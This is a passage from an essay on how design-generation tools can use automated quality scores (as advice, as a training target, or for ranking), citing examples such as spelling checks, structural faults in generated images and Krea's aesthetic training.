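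Advice is the easiest for the designer to overrule, but it saves her the least time because she still looks at everything. It also risks value capture if she starts designing for a higher score, so a written comment is safer than a number. Happy Mag reports that some users of Claude Design already value its blunt feedback, which they compare to a junior designer's.

How best to use a score therefore depends on how likely a sensible user is to disagree with it. Hardly anyone wants a misspelt festival name, so a developer can train against spelling mistakes without limiting the designer much. Lee and colleagues had a similar reason to train against structural faults. When they rewarded only aesthetics and prompt following, the generator could produce extra fingers and malformed limbs that general-purpose judging models often failed to detect. Some artists do want such features, but a tool can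 reasonably require them to ask.

Gloss is different, because plenty of good designers would reject it. A developer who ranks posters by an aesthetic score, and lets users reorder them, gets much of the benefit of training on that score without removing the rough ones. Ranking takes more computation, since the tool has to make many posters to show a few, and it can't help if the generator makes no good posters. Krea takes the greater risk of training on an aesthetic score, then gives users style references and the Raw model so they can move away from the resulting look.
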